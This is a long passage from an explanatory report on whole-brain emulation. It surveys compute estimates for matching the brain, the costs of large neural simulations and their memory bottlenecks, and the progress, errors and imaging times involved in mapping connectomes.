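Carlsmith's report gives the most thorough estimate of how much computing power would match the brain's abilities. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

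Carlsmith prefers to add up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms, which he groups into ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and other forms of signalling, such as chemicals that spread widely through the tissue. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets every cell's signals right can leave out everything else in the cell. He finds it plausible that ordinary signalling and learning together need between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, and that the other forms of signalling would not add a comparable amount.

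Another method, which generalises Moravec's, takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already do and scales up the computing power they need to the whole brain. Earlier estimates made with this method range from about 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second. Carlsmith also considered the visual cortex, and took the results as weak evidence that a range of 10^13 to 10^17 is not much too low.

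Physics may also set an upper limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. A brain uses roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Converting this to a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that reproducing each erasure takes at most about one arithmetic operation. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks matching the brain probably doesn't require more computation than such limits suggest.

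The remaining method is based on communication within the brain. AI Impacts estimated how fast signals travel between the brain's parts, then used the ratio of communication to arithmetic in existing computers to convert this to between about 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly and had not checked it.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. His estimate agrees fairly well with earlier ones, but those are not independent of one another. As Open Philanthropy's report points out, most earlier authors multiplied the number of synapses by firing rates, as Bostrom did, and their answers differ mainly because they used different values for those two quantities. A flaw in this method would make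 all the estimates based on it wrong.

Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough for a machine to turn the same inputs as a brain into equally good outputs. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough to build another. The count gives a number that would be enough, though a cleverer design might need fewer. He explicitly leaves out consciousness and whether the machine would be the same person as anybody. His examples of tasks include reviewing a scientific paper and solving competition mathematics problems. AI systems now do work of this kind without containing a copy of anyone's brain.

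He noticed that experts often disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start with the full complexity of the biology and ask for evidence that a simplification is harmless. The first approach may be sensible for forecasting AI, where another design can make up for a missing detail. The second seems wiser for an emulation whose safety depends on its being the same person.

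### Counting operations for a copied brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power needed for two kinds of brain model that represent every neuron and synapse individually. Both are time-based, meaning the computer updates every part at each time step, typically a tenth of a millisecond.

The richer model divides each neuron into five compartments and applies the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to each, which describe how the voltage changes as channels in the cell's membrane open and close. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which each synapse has a limited store of resources that runs down as it transmits spikes and recovers over time, so a recently active synapse may have a weaker effect.

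The cost is as follows.

- Neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 FLOP/s each = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 FLOP/s each = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- Total: about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Each synapse takes about 80,000 operations per second, because there are 10,000 steps in a second and each step takes about eight operations. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), rounds the total for a human brain to 10^19 operations per second and puts a mouse brain at 5 to 10 × 10^15.

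Synapses account for 98% of the computation. A neuron takes about 43 times as much computation as a synapse, but there are nearly 2,000 synapses for every neuron. The total therefore depends heavily on the number of synapses, which nobody knows well. If the brain has 320 trillion, the top of the range that AI Impacts gives, the total rises to about 2.6 × 10^19.

In some models, neurons would need more computation than synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that highly detailed models could need hundreds of compartments per neuron. If the computation for each neuron rises in proportion to its number of compartments, neurons and synapses need about the same amount at roughly 230 compartments, and neurons need more beyond that. The number of compartments also explains most of the gap between the 2025 total and the roadmap's 10^22 for electrical detail, since the roadmap assumed about 10,000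 per neuron.

The simpler model uses point neurons of the leaky integrate-and-fire kind. Each has a single voltage V, which follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I.

The input current I raises or lowers the voltage V, which decays back towards its resting value V_rest at a rate set by the time constant τ. R is the resistance of the membrane. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Each spike arriving at a synapse produces a current that rises and then fades along a fixed curve.

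Simulating a neuron of this kind takes between 4 and 40 operations per millisecond. For 86 billion neurons that makes 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the neurons alone exceed Moravec's figure for the whole brain. Synapses again require far more computation if the computer updates each one at every step, since even one operation per update would come to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

A programmer can avoid much of this work by keeping one running total per neuron for synaptic currents that fade at the same rate. The computer then needs to process a synapse only when a spike arrives. At one spike per second and a few operations per spike, the synapses would require fewer than 10^15 operations per second. An efficient program for very simple neurons might therefore come within a factor of ten or so of Moravec's figure while including every connection. However, a brain made of such simple neurons might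 not be the same brain.

Both models omit long-term changes in the synapses, so an emulation of either kind could not form new memories. They also omit glia and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions. Slow processes need few updates and may add little arithmetic, but researchers would still have to discover the rules they follow. The totals also exclude the computing needed to fit the model to measurements, which Zanichelli and colleagues could not estimate reliably.

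### Are neurons simple?

All the lower estimates depend on simplifying the neuron. Bostrom thought it a good bet that simple, standardised units could replace real neurons, because a network can probably be intelligent with many kinds of unit. He may well be right, as the success of artificial neural networks suggests. But his argument is about intelligence in general, and it may not apply to a copied brain, because the brain's connections developed among real neurons and were not designed or trained to work with simple units.

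There is some evidence that the electrical behaviour of a neuron is simpler than the machinery that produces it. Eugene Izhikevich devised a model with only two variables that reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, including regular firing and bursts. It can run at 10 to 40 operations per millisecond, while a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron needs from a few hundred to more than a thousand. But as Zanichelli and colleagues note, Izhikevich's model can need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond to give accurate results, so some of the reduction in computation comes from accepting errors.

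The stronger evidence against modelling neurons as simple units comes from dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. A point neuron, the simple model, only adds its inputs. In a real neuron, several inputs arriving close together on one branch can set off a local electrical event that the same inputs would not cause if they were scattered. A single neuron may therefore perform some of the computation that modellers usually assign to a network.

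David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured this complexity in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They took a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its output from its synaptic inputs. They needed a network with five to eight layers. A network with a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the model's NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the local voltage.

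The result is good evidence that a point neuron leaves out something that affects when such a cell fires. It is weaker evidence that each neuron needs as much computing as a deep network. The network's size shows how much was enough for one method of imitating the neuron, but a few well-chosen equations might do the same with less computing. Carlsmith's review suggests that two to five compartments may capture the important interactions in many situations, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues chose five for their richer model. The neuron in the 2021 experiment was itself a computer model, so the experiment could not reveal complications missing from that model.

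Researchers also don't know how much these effects matter to the behaviour of a whole brain. Errors in single neurons might average out, or they might build up as they pass from one neuron to the next. Researchers could find out by running detailed and simplified simulations of the same small brain and comparing the results.

### What happened when computers passed 10^14

IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, within the period Bostrom had predicted. No emulation has followed, although the hardware has become far cheaper. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, a single graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at about 4 × 10^17, had passed Bostrom's upper estimate.

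The failure shows that fast hardware was not enough by itself, but neither Moravec nor Bostrom had claimed that it was. It is very weak evidence about whether 10^14 is the right number. Nobody had a map of a human brain to run, or a program that could have matched a brain's abilities at that speed, so there would have been no emulation in 2005 whether the figure was correct or a million times too low. For the same reason, the failure doesn't show that the missing map was the only obstacle.

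The Blue Brain project, which IBM and the Swiss university EPFL began in the same year, 2005, gave a better guide to the computing power needed to copy neurons. It planned to model 10,000 neurons from the cortex in detail on a computer capable of 2.28 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That is about 2.3 billion operations per second for each neuron, compared with Moravec's thousand. Bostrom calculated that a whole brain at this level of detail would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but at the same rate per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need about 2 × 10^20. Blue Gene/L, which had just passed Moravec's estimate, would have had to be about 750,000 times faster to reach that figure.

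## What it takes to run a brain-sized simulation

Several teams have simulated networks with about as many neurons as a human brain. These simulations ran tens to hundreds of times slower than real time, mainly because computers are slow to move the data that describe the synapses. No team had a map of the individual connections in a whole mammalian brain, so the teams generated most of the wiring at random, based on averages.

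### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain project aimed to build a digital rodent brain. It started with one small column of a rat's cortex, containing 10,000 neurons. The team simulated the column on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer, modelling each neuron down to the ion channels in its membrane. The data came mainly from about 15,000 experiments by project leader Henry Markram's laboratory and others. The European Union pursued related goals in the Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 with a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade.

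In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but says that several of its original goals proved harder than expected. One result he cites is a partial rat model with 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the roughly 200 million in a rat. To model the whole human brain, the Human Brain Project relied mostly on The Virtual Brain, software that tracks the average activity of large groups of neurons. Such a model has no individual synapses, so it could not be a copy of a particular person.

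Modellers lacked data on the brain's wiring as well as fast enough computers. The largest piece of rodent brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to trace its wiring is about a cubic millimetre, so they have to assume how the rest connects.

### Networks with tens of billions of neurons

The largest simulations use point neurons. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes one with 86 billion neurons and lists the main earlier simulations. The table gives its figures, except those for the cerebellum, which come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

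| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Times slower than real time | Where the wiring came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network on the K computer | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | K computer, 63,504 nodes | 322 | Rules based on distance between neurons |
| IBM's Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Blue Gene/Q | 388 | Pattern based on the macaque brain |
| Human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 | Distance rules fitted to anatomical averages |
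| Human-scale whole brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 | Random, weighted by brain scans |

(A node is one of the many separate computers that make up a supercomputer. A GPU is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel.)

Neuron counts can make a simulation look more complete than it is. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, but the simulated ones have only about 80 synapses each. Lu and colleagues gave their model 1,000 incoming synapses per neuron in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum and brainstem. The model has 47.8 trillion synapses in total, 28% of the 170 trillion in a human brain. They also updated it once per millisecond, while Zanichelli and colleagues assume ten updates per millisecond in their operation counts.

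The simulation ran more slowly when the network was more active. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired an average of 7 times a second, and 119 seconds at 30. People usually quote the slower figure, as "1/120 of real time", although real cortical neurons fire at a rate closer to 7 times a second. GPUs account for much of the speed. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), an earlier paper on the same system, found that it ran about ten times as fast as NEST, a widely used simulation program, did on ordinary processors.

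NEST now has a GPU version. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) project that it could handle 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the scale of the human cerebral cortex, on JUPITER, a new European supercomputer. Their largest actual simulations used 1,024 GPUs on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, to run a randomly wired network of about 230 million point neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. To find out whether larger networks would fit, they had four GPUs each build only their own share of the network, which tests memory and set-up time but doesn't simulate any neural activity.

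The same team also ran a more realistic network of 32 visual areas of macaque cortex. It has 4.1 million point neurons and 24 billion synapses, and ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs. The model includes only one square millimetre of each area, with natural densities of neurons and synapses.

### A mouse cortex with detailed neurons

The most detailed of the recent large simulations models the whole mouse cortex. American and Japanese researchers ran it on the supercomputer Fugaku. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), it has nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Each neuron is a branching tree of compartments with its own electrical equations. The Allen Institute supplied the data on cell types and on connections between regions. One second of brain activity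 took about 32 seconds to compute, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, so if the run used all of them, each node handled about 60 neurons. A human brain has roughly 6,500 times as many synapses as this model. At the same efficiency, simulating one in real time would take about 200,000 Fugakus, or some 10^23 operations per second of rated speed. The 2025 estimate for neurons with five compartments was only 1.4 × 10^19. Most of the gap probably comes from the number of compartments in each neuron and from the small share of a computer's rated speed that a brain model can use. Better software might close some of it, but the comparison is still a reason not to treat an operation count as the size of the machine needed.

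Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, called the run a technical feat but "only the first step". The simulated cortex was in a resting state, with no task to perform.

### Why faster arithmetic is not enough

To update a synapse, a processor has to fetch the synapse's current state from memory, do a few operations on it and write the result back. For most brain models the fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic.

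The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition includes a calculation that shows how large the difference is. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the memo's appendices, where the calculation appears, but the multiplication is easy to check. Suppose each synapse needs 16 bytes of memory and the computer updates all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second:

1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 16 bytes × 10^4 updates per second = 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second.

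An H100, a GPU that Nvidia makes for AI data centres, can read about 3 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory. Reading the synapses would therefore take about 9 million H100s, while the arithmetic would take only 209,000. An H100 could do about 360 operations in the time it takes to read one synapse, but the model requires only about eight.

The run by Lu and colleagues shows the same imbalance in practice. Each of their GPUs could in theory do 9 trillion operations per second, but even in the fastest part of the calculation it did only 0.15 trillion, less than 2% of that. They concluded that memory and communication, not computation, were the bottleneck.

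Faster processors have made this imbalance worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for the speed of reading memory and 1.4-fold for the speed of links between chips. Memory capacity has lagged too. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004, and the American supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). El Capitan therefore has 540 times as much memory but calculates about 42,000 times as fast. Computers passed 10^14 operations per second long ago, but that is little help in estimating when they could run a brain model at a useful speed.

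Links between chips matter because a neuron's targets may be on thousands of other chips, and a signal must reach all of them each time it fires. Golosio and colleagues identify this traffic as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. To test how wiring affects speed, Lu and colleagues built an artificial network in which each small region connected to only two neighbours. It ran much faster than a network of the same size with brain-like connections. They recovered part of the difference by putting neurons that communicate a lot on the same GPU, but no arrangement can make all of a real brain's many long connections local.

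Arithmetic matters more when the neurons are detailed, because each has many equations to solve, but even then it may not be the limiting factor. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis which found that memory speed and delays between chips were important bottlenecks for every type of model it examined, including those with multi-compartment neurons.

### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

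Most updates in a time-based simulation do little. If a neuron fires once a second and the computer simulates each second in 10,000 steps, 9,999 of the updates at each of its synapses only calculate the synapse's gradual return towards rest.

An event-driven simulation skips those updates. It works like this:

1. For each synapse, the program stores the state after the last spike and the time of that spike.
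2. When a neuron fires, the program looks up the synapses on its axon and schedules the spike to arrive at each after the right delay.
3. When the spike arrives, the program works out how much time has passed since the last one and calculates in a single step how far the synapse has recovered.
4. It applies the effect of the new spike, passing current to the receiving neuron and reducing the synapse's resources.
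5. It saves the new state and time, and does nothing more to that synapse until the next spike.

The third step is possible because the recovery follows a known curve. In the Tsodyks–Markram model, if x is the share of a synapse's resources that is available, then after a time Δt without spikes the share is

1 − (1 − x) × e^(−Δt/τ),

where τ sets the speed of recovery. Suppose a spike leaves x at 0.5, τ is half a second and the next spike comes one second later. The formula gives 0.93 straight away, where a time-based program would take 10,000 small steps to reach nearly the same number.

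The 2026 memo counts about 100 operations for each spike at a synapse. At one spike per second, that is 800 times fewer than the 80,000 operations per second in the time-based version. The reduction for the whole brain is much smaller because the electrical state of Hodgkin–Huxley neurons changes continuously and still has to be updated at every step. Those updates still take 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the total falls from 1.4 × 10^19 to about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a factor of 44.

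The saving shrinks as neurons fire more often. At 30 spikes per second, the same calculation gives a factor of about 17. Tracking many simultaneous events also takes time, and the synapses that need updating are scattered through memory, which a GPU reads much more slowly than data stored in order. Some models of learning add to the work by following the calcium level at each synapse, which may need frequent updates between spikes. The memo allows for this extra work by assuming a factor of 10 to 50. However, the published tests it relies on used single GPUs, so the overhead of passing spikes among thousands of chips is largely a guess.

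Neuromorphic chips build artificial neurons and synapses into hardware and do most of their computing only when a neuron fires. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 such machines to match the number of neurons in a human brain, and more than 1,300 to match the number of synapses. These figures describe the machine's capacity, and nobody has used Hala Point to run a copy of a brain.

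### How many chips one emulation would need

Event-driven simulation greatly reduces how often the computer has to read each synapse, but it still has to store all of them. The memo's estimate of the chips needed for one emulation in real time therefore depends mainly on memory. The estimate has five steps:

1. Start with the 2025 figures for five-compartment neurons, which are 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and, at 16 bytes per synapse, 2.7 petabytes.
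2. Add long-term plasticity, which roughly doubles both, to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s and 5 petabytes.
3. Use event-driven simulation, which divides the arithmetic by 10 to 50 and leaves the memory unchanged.
4. Store and process most numbers at half the usual precision. An H100 then works twice as fast, and the memory falls to about 3.5 petabytes.
5. Delete the weakest synapses, which brings the memory down to between 1 and 2 petabytes.

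The memo's estimate is 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s and 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. The upper chip count leaves out the last step of the calculation. It is 3.5 petabytes divided by the 80 gigabytes that each chip holds, or about 44,000.

The memo appears to count the gain from half precision twice, because it halves the number of operations and also divides by the chip's doubled speed. Correcting this raises the number of chips needed for arithmetic in the central case from about 5,000 to about 9,000. The final range stays the same, because memory requires more chips than arithmetic does in every case.

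Deleting weak synapses is the most doubtful step. The memo assumes that a program could remove between 50% and 90% of them, because a brain has many weak synapses and few strong ones. Nobody has tested this in a detailed brain simulation. Deletion might leave a person's speech and reasoning intact but change what they remember or how they learn afterwards, and both would matter to a safety project. Without deletion, the estimate is about 40,000 chips, or 56,000 if the variables that control learning need full precision, which the memo says is possible. If the brain has 320 trillion synapses instead of 170 trillion, the 40,000 rises to about 80,000. A model with hundreds of compartments per neuron would need even more.

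Existing computers have enough memory for the unpruned version, which needs 3.5 petabytes. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes, and xAI's Colossus had 100,000 H100s, and therefore 8 petabytes, when Zanichelli and colleagues described it. The Allen Institute expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre. If five compartments per neuron are enough, memory would be expensive but probably wouldn't prevent a simulation. Nobody has yet shown that software can deliver spikes to so many chips in real time.

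### Wiring drawn from averages

The large runs show that existing computers can store and update a network with as many neurons as a human brain. The programs generated most of the connections by statistical rules, so the runs are not evidence that anyone has reproduced a brain.

Lu and colleagues made the most serious attempt to base a human-scale network on data from living people. They divided the brain into cubes three millimetres across. Structural MRI scans gave the number of neurons in each cube. Diffusion imaging, which follows the movement of water along bundles of nerve fibres, gave the probability that neurons in one cube connect to neurons in another. PET scans helped set the share of connections that leave each cube, and studies of cats supplied the layout of circuits within the cortex. The program then chose the individual connections at random. An average cube of cortex contains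 about 830,000 neurons, and the scans do not show which of them connect to which.

The researchers set the synapse strengths by a similar procedure. The full model has more than 10 trillion adjustable values, far too many to fit one by one, so they assumed that the values for neurons of the same type in the same small region follow the same distribution. They used a smaller network of 200 million neurons to fit these distributions to brain scans, then drew the full network's values at random from the fitted distributions.

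The fitted model's simulated scan signals had a correlation of 0.75 with real ones across the cortex, and its predictions of how people would rate the emotional content of pictures had a correlation of about 0.65 with their ratings. But the researchers had adjusted the model to follow scan signals, so the first result partly shows that the adjustment worked. Both results compare averages over very large groups of neurons. Running the program again with different random numbers would produce a different set of 47.8 trillion connections, which should match the scans about as well.

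It is also unclear how much of even this detail the computer stored. Lu and colleagues describe tables that list the source, type and strength of every connection, but Golosio and colleagues say the system does not store information about individual synapses. The GPUs had a total of 224 terabytes of memory, or 4.7 bytes per synapse. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes almost that much, leaving practically no room for anything else about the connection.

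Lu and colleagues call the brain structure in their model "personalized" and list the scans as those of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. If the scans are of his own brain, the model has roughly the right number of neurons in each part and roughly the right density of connections between parts. It lacks the particular connections his experiences formed, because no scan of a living person can show them.

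## Mapping the wiring: imaging, tracing and proofreading

Anatomists have mapped the whole nervous systems of a worm and a fruit fly by imaging dead tissue finely enough to show single synapses. They have also imaged about a cubic millimetre each of mouse and human cortex this way. A human brain is roughly 1.2 million times the size of either sample. Until recently, most of the cost of a large map came from correcting errors made by the software that traces neurons through the images. AI is cutting that cost quickly, so slicing and imaging become the larger part of the work for a mouse brain and probably for a human one.

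### From a brain to a stack of images

Technicians preserve the brain's structure by pumping a fixative through the animal's blood vessels as it dies. They then stain the tissue with a heavy metal such as osmium, which binds to cell membranes and makes the outline of each neuron visible under an electron microscope.

The images must be sharp enough to show the smallest structures. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide, but the gap between the two cells it connects is only 20 to 30 nanometres, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points closer than about 250 nanometres, which is why nearly every existing connectome comes from electron microscopes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres a side. At 10 nanometres, the thinnest axons are about five voxels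 across.

Electrons don't travel far through tissue, so electron microscopes have to image it in very thin layers. In one method, a machine cuts slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and the microscope passes a beam through each. Davi Bock's laboratory imaged a female fly's brain this way, producing 21 million images according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* describes the same collection as about 7,000 images and 106 terabytes, presumably because it counts each slice as one image, stitched together from about 3,000 smaller ones.

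In another method, the microscope images the surface of a solid block, a beam of ions removes the top 5 to 20 nanometres, and the cycle repeats. This gives equally fine detail in all three directions, which makes neurons easier to follow, but it is slow. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes imaging a male fly's brain and nerve cord with seven of these microscopes. Covering 0.082 cubic millimetres, or 160 trillion voxels, took 13 months, an average of about 670,000 voxels per second for each microscope. At that speed, one microscope would need more than 20,000 years to image a mouse brain.

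Faster microscopes split the electron beam so that it scans many spots at once. The best have 91 beams and can record up to 3.6 billion voxels per second in short bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues expect an average of 100 to 200 million voxels per second after accounting for breakdowns and sample changes.

### How software traces a neuron

Each image must then be lined up with its neighbours, because slices stretch and shift. Zanichelli and colleagues describe misalignment as a dominant cause of later tracing errors. The best methods have reduced it to 0.06% of image pairs in some datasets. One millimetre of axon can pass through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, so even at that rate it would cross about 30 misaligned pairs.

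The next step is segmentation. Tracing by hand took an average of 11 hours per neuron in early dense reconstructions, which is far too slow for a large brain. One widely used program, the flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a cell and adds neighbouring voxels until it reaches the membrane. According to *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, engineers usually run it in two stages. The first uses very cautious settings, which break neurons into many small pieces but almost never join two different cells. The second joins the pieces that seem to belong together.

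A separate program finds the synapses. In the male fly, it found 46 million sites where neurons send signals and 312 million where neurons receive them (one sending site in a fly usually connects to several receiving sites). About 18% of the synapses it reported were false (precision 0.82), and it missed about 19% of the real ones (recall 0.81).

### Why small errors matter so much

Segmentation software makes two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into separate pieces, and a merge joins parts of different neurons. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* explains that a split leaves a mapped cell missing an axon or dendrite, while a merge gives it one that belongs to another cell.

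A single tracing mistake can misplace thousands of synapses. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or about 4,400 per neuron. If the software loses track of an axon just where it leaves the cell body, the neuron appears to send no signals, and every synapse further along the axon is assigned to a fragment with no cell body. If the software instead joins that axon to a neighbouring cell, the map shows the neighbour sending signals to thousands of neurons it isn't connected to. The same mistake near the tip of a branch might affect only two or three synapses.

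Long axons are especially vulnerable. If the chance of an error in each image is p, the chance of following an axon correctly through n images is

(1 − p)^n.

If the software makes one mistake in a million images, it will trace a one-millimetre axon through its 50,000 images correctly about 95% of the time. An axon that runs ten centimetres across a human brain passes through five million images, and the software will trace less than 1% of such axons without a mistake. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real errors cluster where the tissue is damaged or the images are poor, but it shows why software that works well on a small sample may fail on a whole brain.

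### Proofreading

People find and correct these mistakes on a screen, rotating each neuron in three dimensions and checking doubtful places against the original images. They attach missing branches and cut off ones that belong to other cells. Large projects use software that lets many people edit the same map at once. The proofreaders of a female fly's brain and nerve cord included academic neurobiologists, dedicated teams at Princeton and elsewhere, and members of the public, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in June 2026.

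Every neuron has one nucleus, so the team started from the nuclei that software had found and followed each cell outwards. Many sensory neurons have their cell bodies outside the brain and nerve cord, so the team found these by marking every fibre in a cross-section of each nerve and tracing it inwards. They then worked through the leftover fragments that had more than 100 outgoing connections, starting with the largest.

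This order of work is efficient, but it often leaves small fragments unattached. Berg and colleagues used a similar cut-off of 100 connections for the male fly and are confident that they found essentially all of its traceable neurons. Those neurons account for 94% of the sites that send signals but only 42% of the sites that receive them, and 40.1% of connections have both ends on proofread neurons. These figures are about as good as those for earlier fly maps, or better.

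A complete connectome therefore has nearly all the neurons but may lack most of the synapses. The missing synapses matter less where two neurons share many. If the map misses each synapse independently with a probability of 60%, it will still show at least one synapse of a five-synapse connection 92% of the time, but it will miss a single-synapse connection 60% of the time.

Users of the earlier female map often discard weak connections. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* explains that automatic detection is highly accurate for pairs of neurons that share at least five synapses, and that stronger connections tend to recur across individuals. A five-synapse threshold is therefore sensible for studying flies in general, but less suitable for copying one individual, because the discarded connections probably include many of those that distinguish one brain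 from another.

### The maps so far

The table shows how much researchers have mapped and how far they have got with the corrections.

| Map | Tissue | Neurons | Cost or labour | Proofread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 1986 | Whole nervous system | About 300 | $16,500 per neuron | All, traced by hand |
| FlyWire female fly, 2024 | Whole brain | 139,255 | About $100 per neuron | All |
| Male fly, 2026 | Brain and nerve cord, 0.082 mm³ | 166,700 | 44 person-years of proofreading | Essentially all traceable neurons |
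| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain | 70,000 recorded while alive | More than $10 million | In progress |
| MICrONS mouse, 2025 | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | About 120,000 | Over a million edits | Under 2% of neurons |
| H01 human, 2024 | About 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | About 16,000 | Over 3.5 hours per neuron | 104 neurons |

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues made the worm map by hand in Cambridge, combining images from several animals. It cost about $5 million in today's money. Laboratories have since mapped nine more worms, of both sexes and at various stages of growth. The first map of an adult fly came almost 40 years after the first worm map.

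FlyWire, an online project based at Princeton, brought together scientists and experienced proofreaders, who began correcting the AI segmentation of the fly brain in 2019. Its map has more than 50 million synapses. Schons gives a cost of about $100 per neuron for recent work on small animals in general. At that rate, a fly brain would cost around $14 million.

The largest finished map is of the male fruit fly's central nervous system. According to Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025), the Virginia research campus imaged the tissue, Google segmented the images, and experts at Janelia and Cambridge proofread the result. The team released a first version in October 2025, and *Cell* published the final paper in September 2026. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) gives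 the final counts as 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. At 2,000 working hours a year, 44 person-years of work comes to about half an hour per neuron.

Earlier fly maps helped the proofreaders find mistakes. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the male's neurons to a known cell type in those maps, and a neuron that looks quite unlike its counterparts in other flies is an obvious place to check for errors. Proofreaders of a human brain map would not have this help because, although human neurons also fall into types, one person's brain has no neuron-by-neuron counterpart in another person's, particularly in the connections that experience has changed.

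Several teams have imaged whole zebrafish larvae. In the most ambitious project, Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one fish during behavioural tasks and then scanned its brain. Schons reported that the team expected to finish mapping the wiring in 2026. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* still described the group's work on fish and mice as ongoing.

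The mouse map comes from MICrONS, a programme funded by a US intelligence research agency, and combines recordings of activity with wiring. According to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, people and programs had made 1,046,656 corrections by 16 September 2024, but unevenly, because individual scientists corrected the neurons they needed for their own studies. By January 2025 proofreaders had cleaned up a little over 1,700 axons, which had more than 500,000 confirmed connections to cells within the sample. For a study of how neurons with similar responses connect, people corrected the cells that send signals, while a program called NEURD removed wrongly attached pieces from the cells that receive them.

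The human sample contains less than a millionth of a brain, and more than 99% of its neurons still need proofreading. It shows that the imaging works on human tissue, but the map can't yet be simulated as a circuit.

Bock is using a $19 million project to offer electron microscopy to researchers who need smaller maps for comparison. He told The Transmitter in October 2026 that he would rather not look for another "Mount Everest" connectome, such as that of a larger brain.

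### How long imaging would take

One cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels of 10 nanometres. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so it contains 5 × 10^17. A 91-beam microscope recording 200 million voxels per second would need

5 × 10^17 ÷ (2 × 10^8) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds,

or about 80 years. Twenty of them could finish in four years if they ran day and night.

That estimate is optimistic. At the lower rate of 100 million voxels per second, the same twenty microscopes would take eight years. The Allen Institute is using two 91-beam microscopes in a five-year project to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, about 2% of the whole. Extrapolating from that project, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes. That is 200 to 250 years of microscope time, roughly three times the simple estimate.

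A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Imaging it would produce 1.2 × 10^21 voxels and take about 190,000 microscope-years at the optimistic rate. To finish in ten years, a project would need 19,000 of the fastest existing electron microscopes, and only a handful of facilities have even a few.

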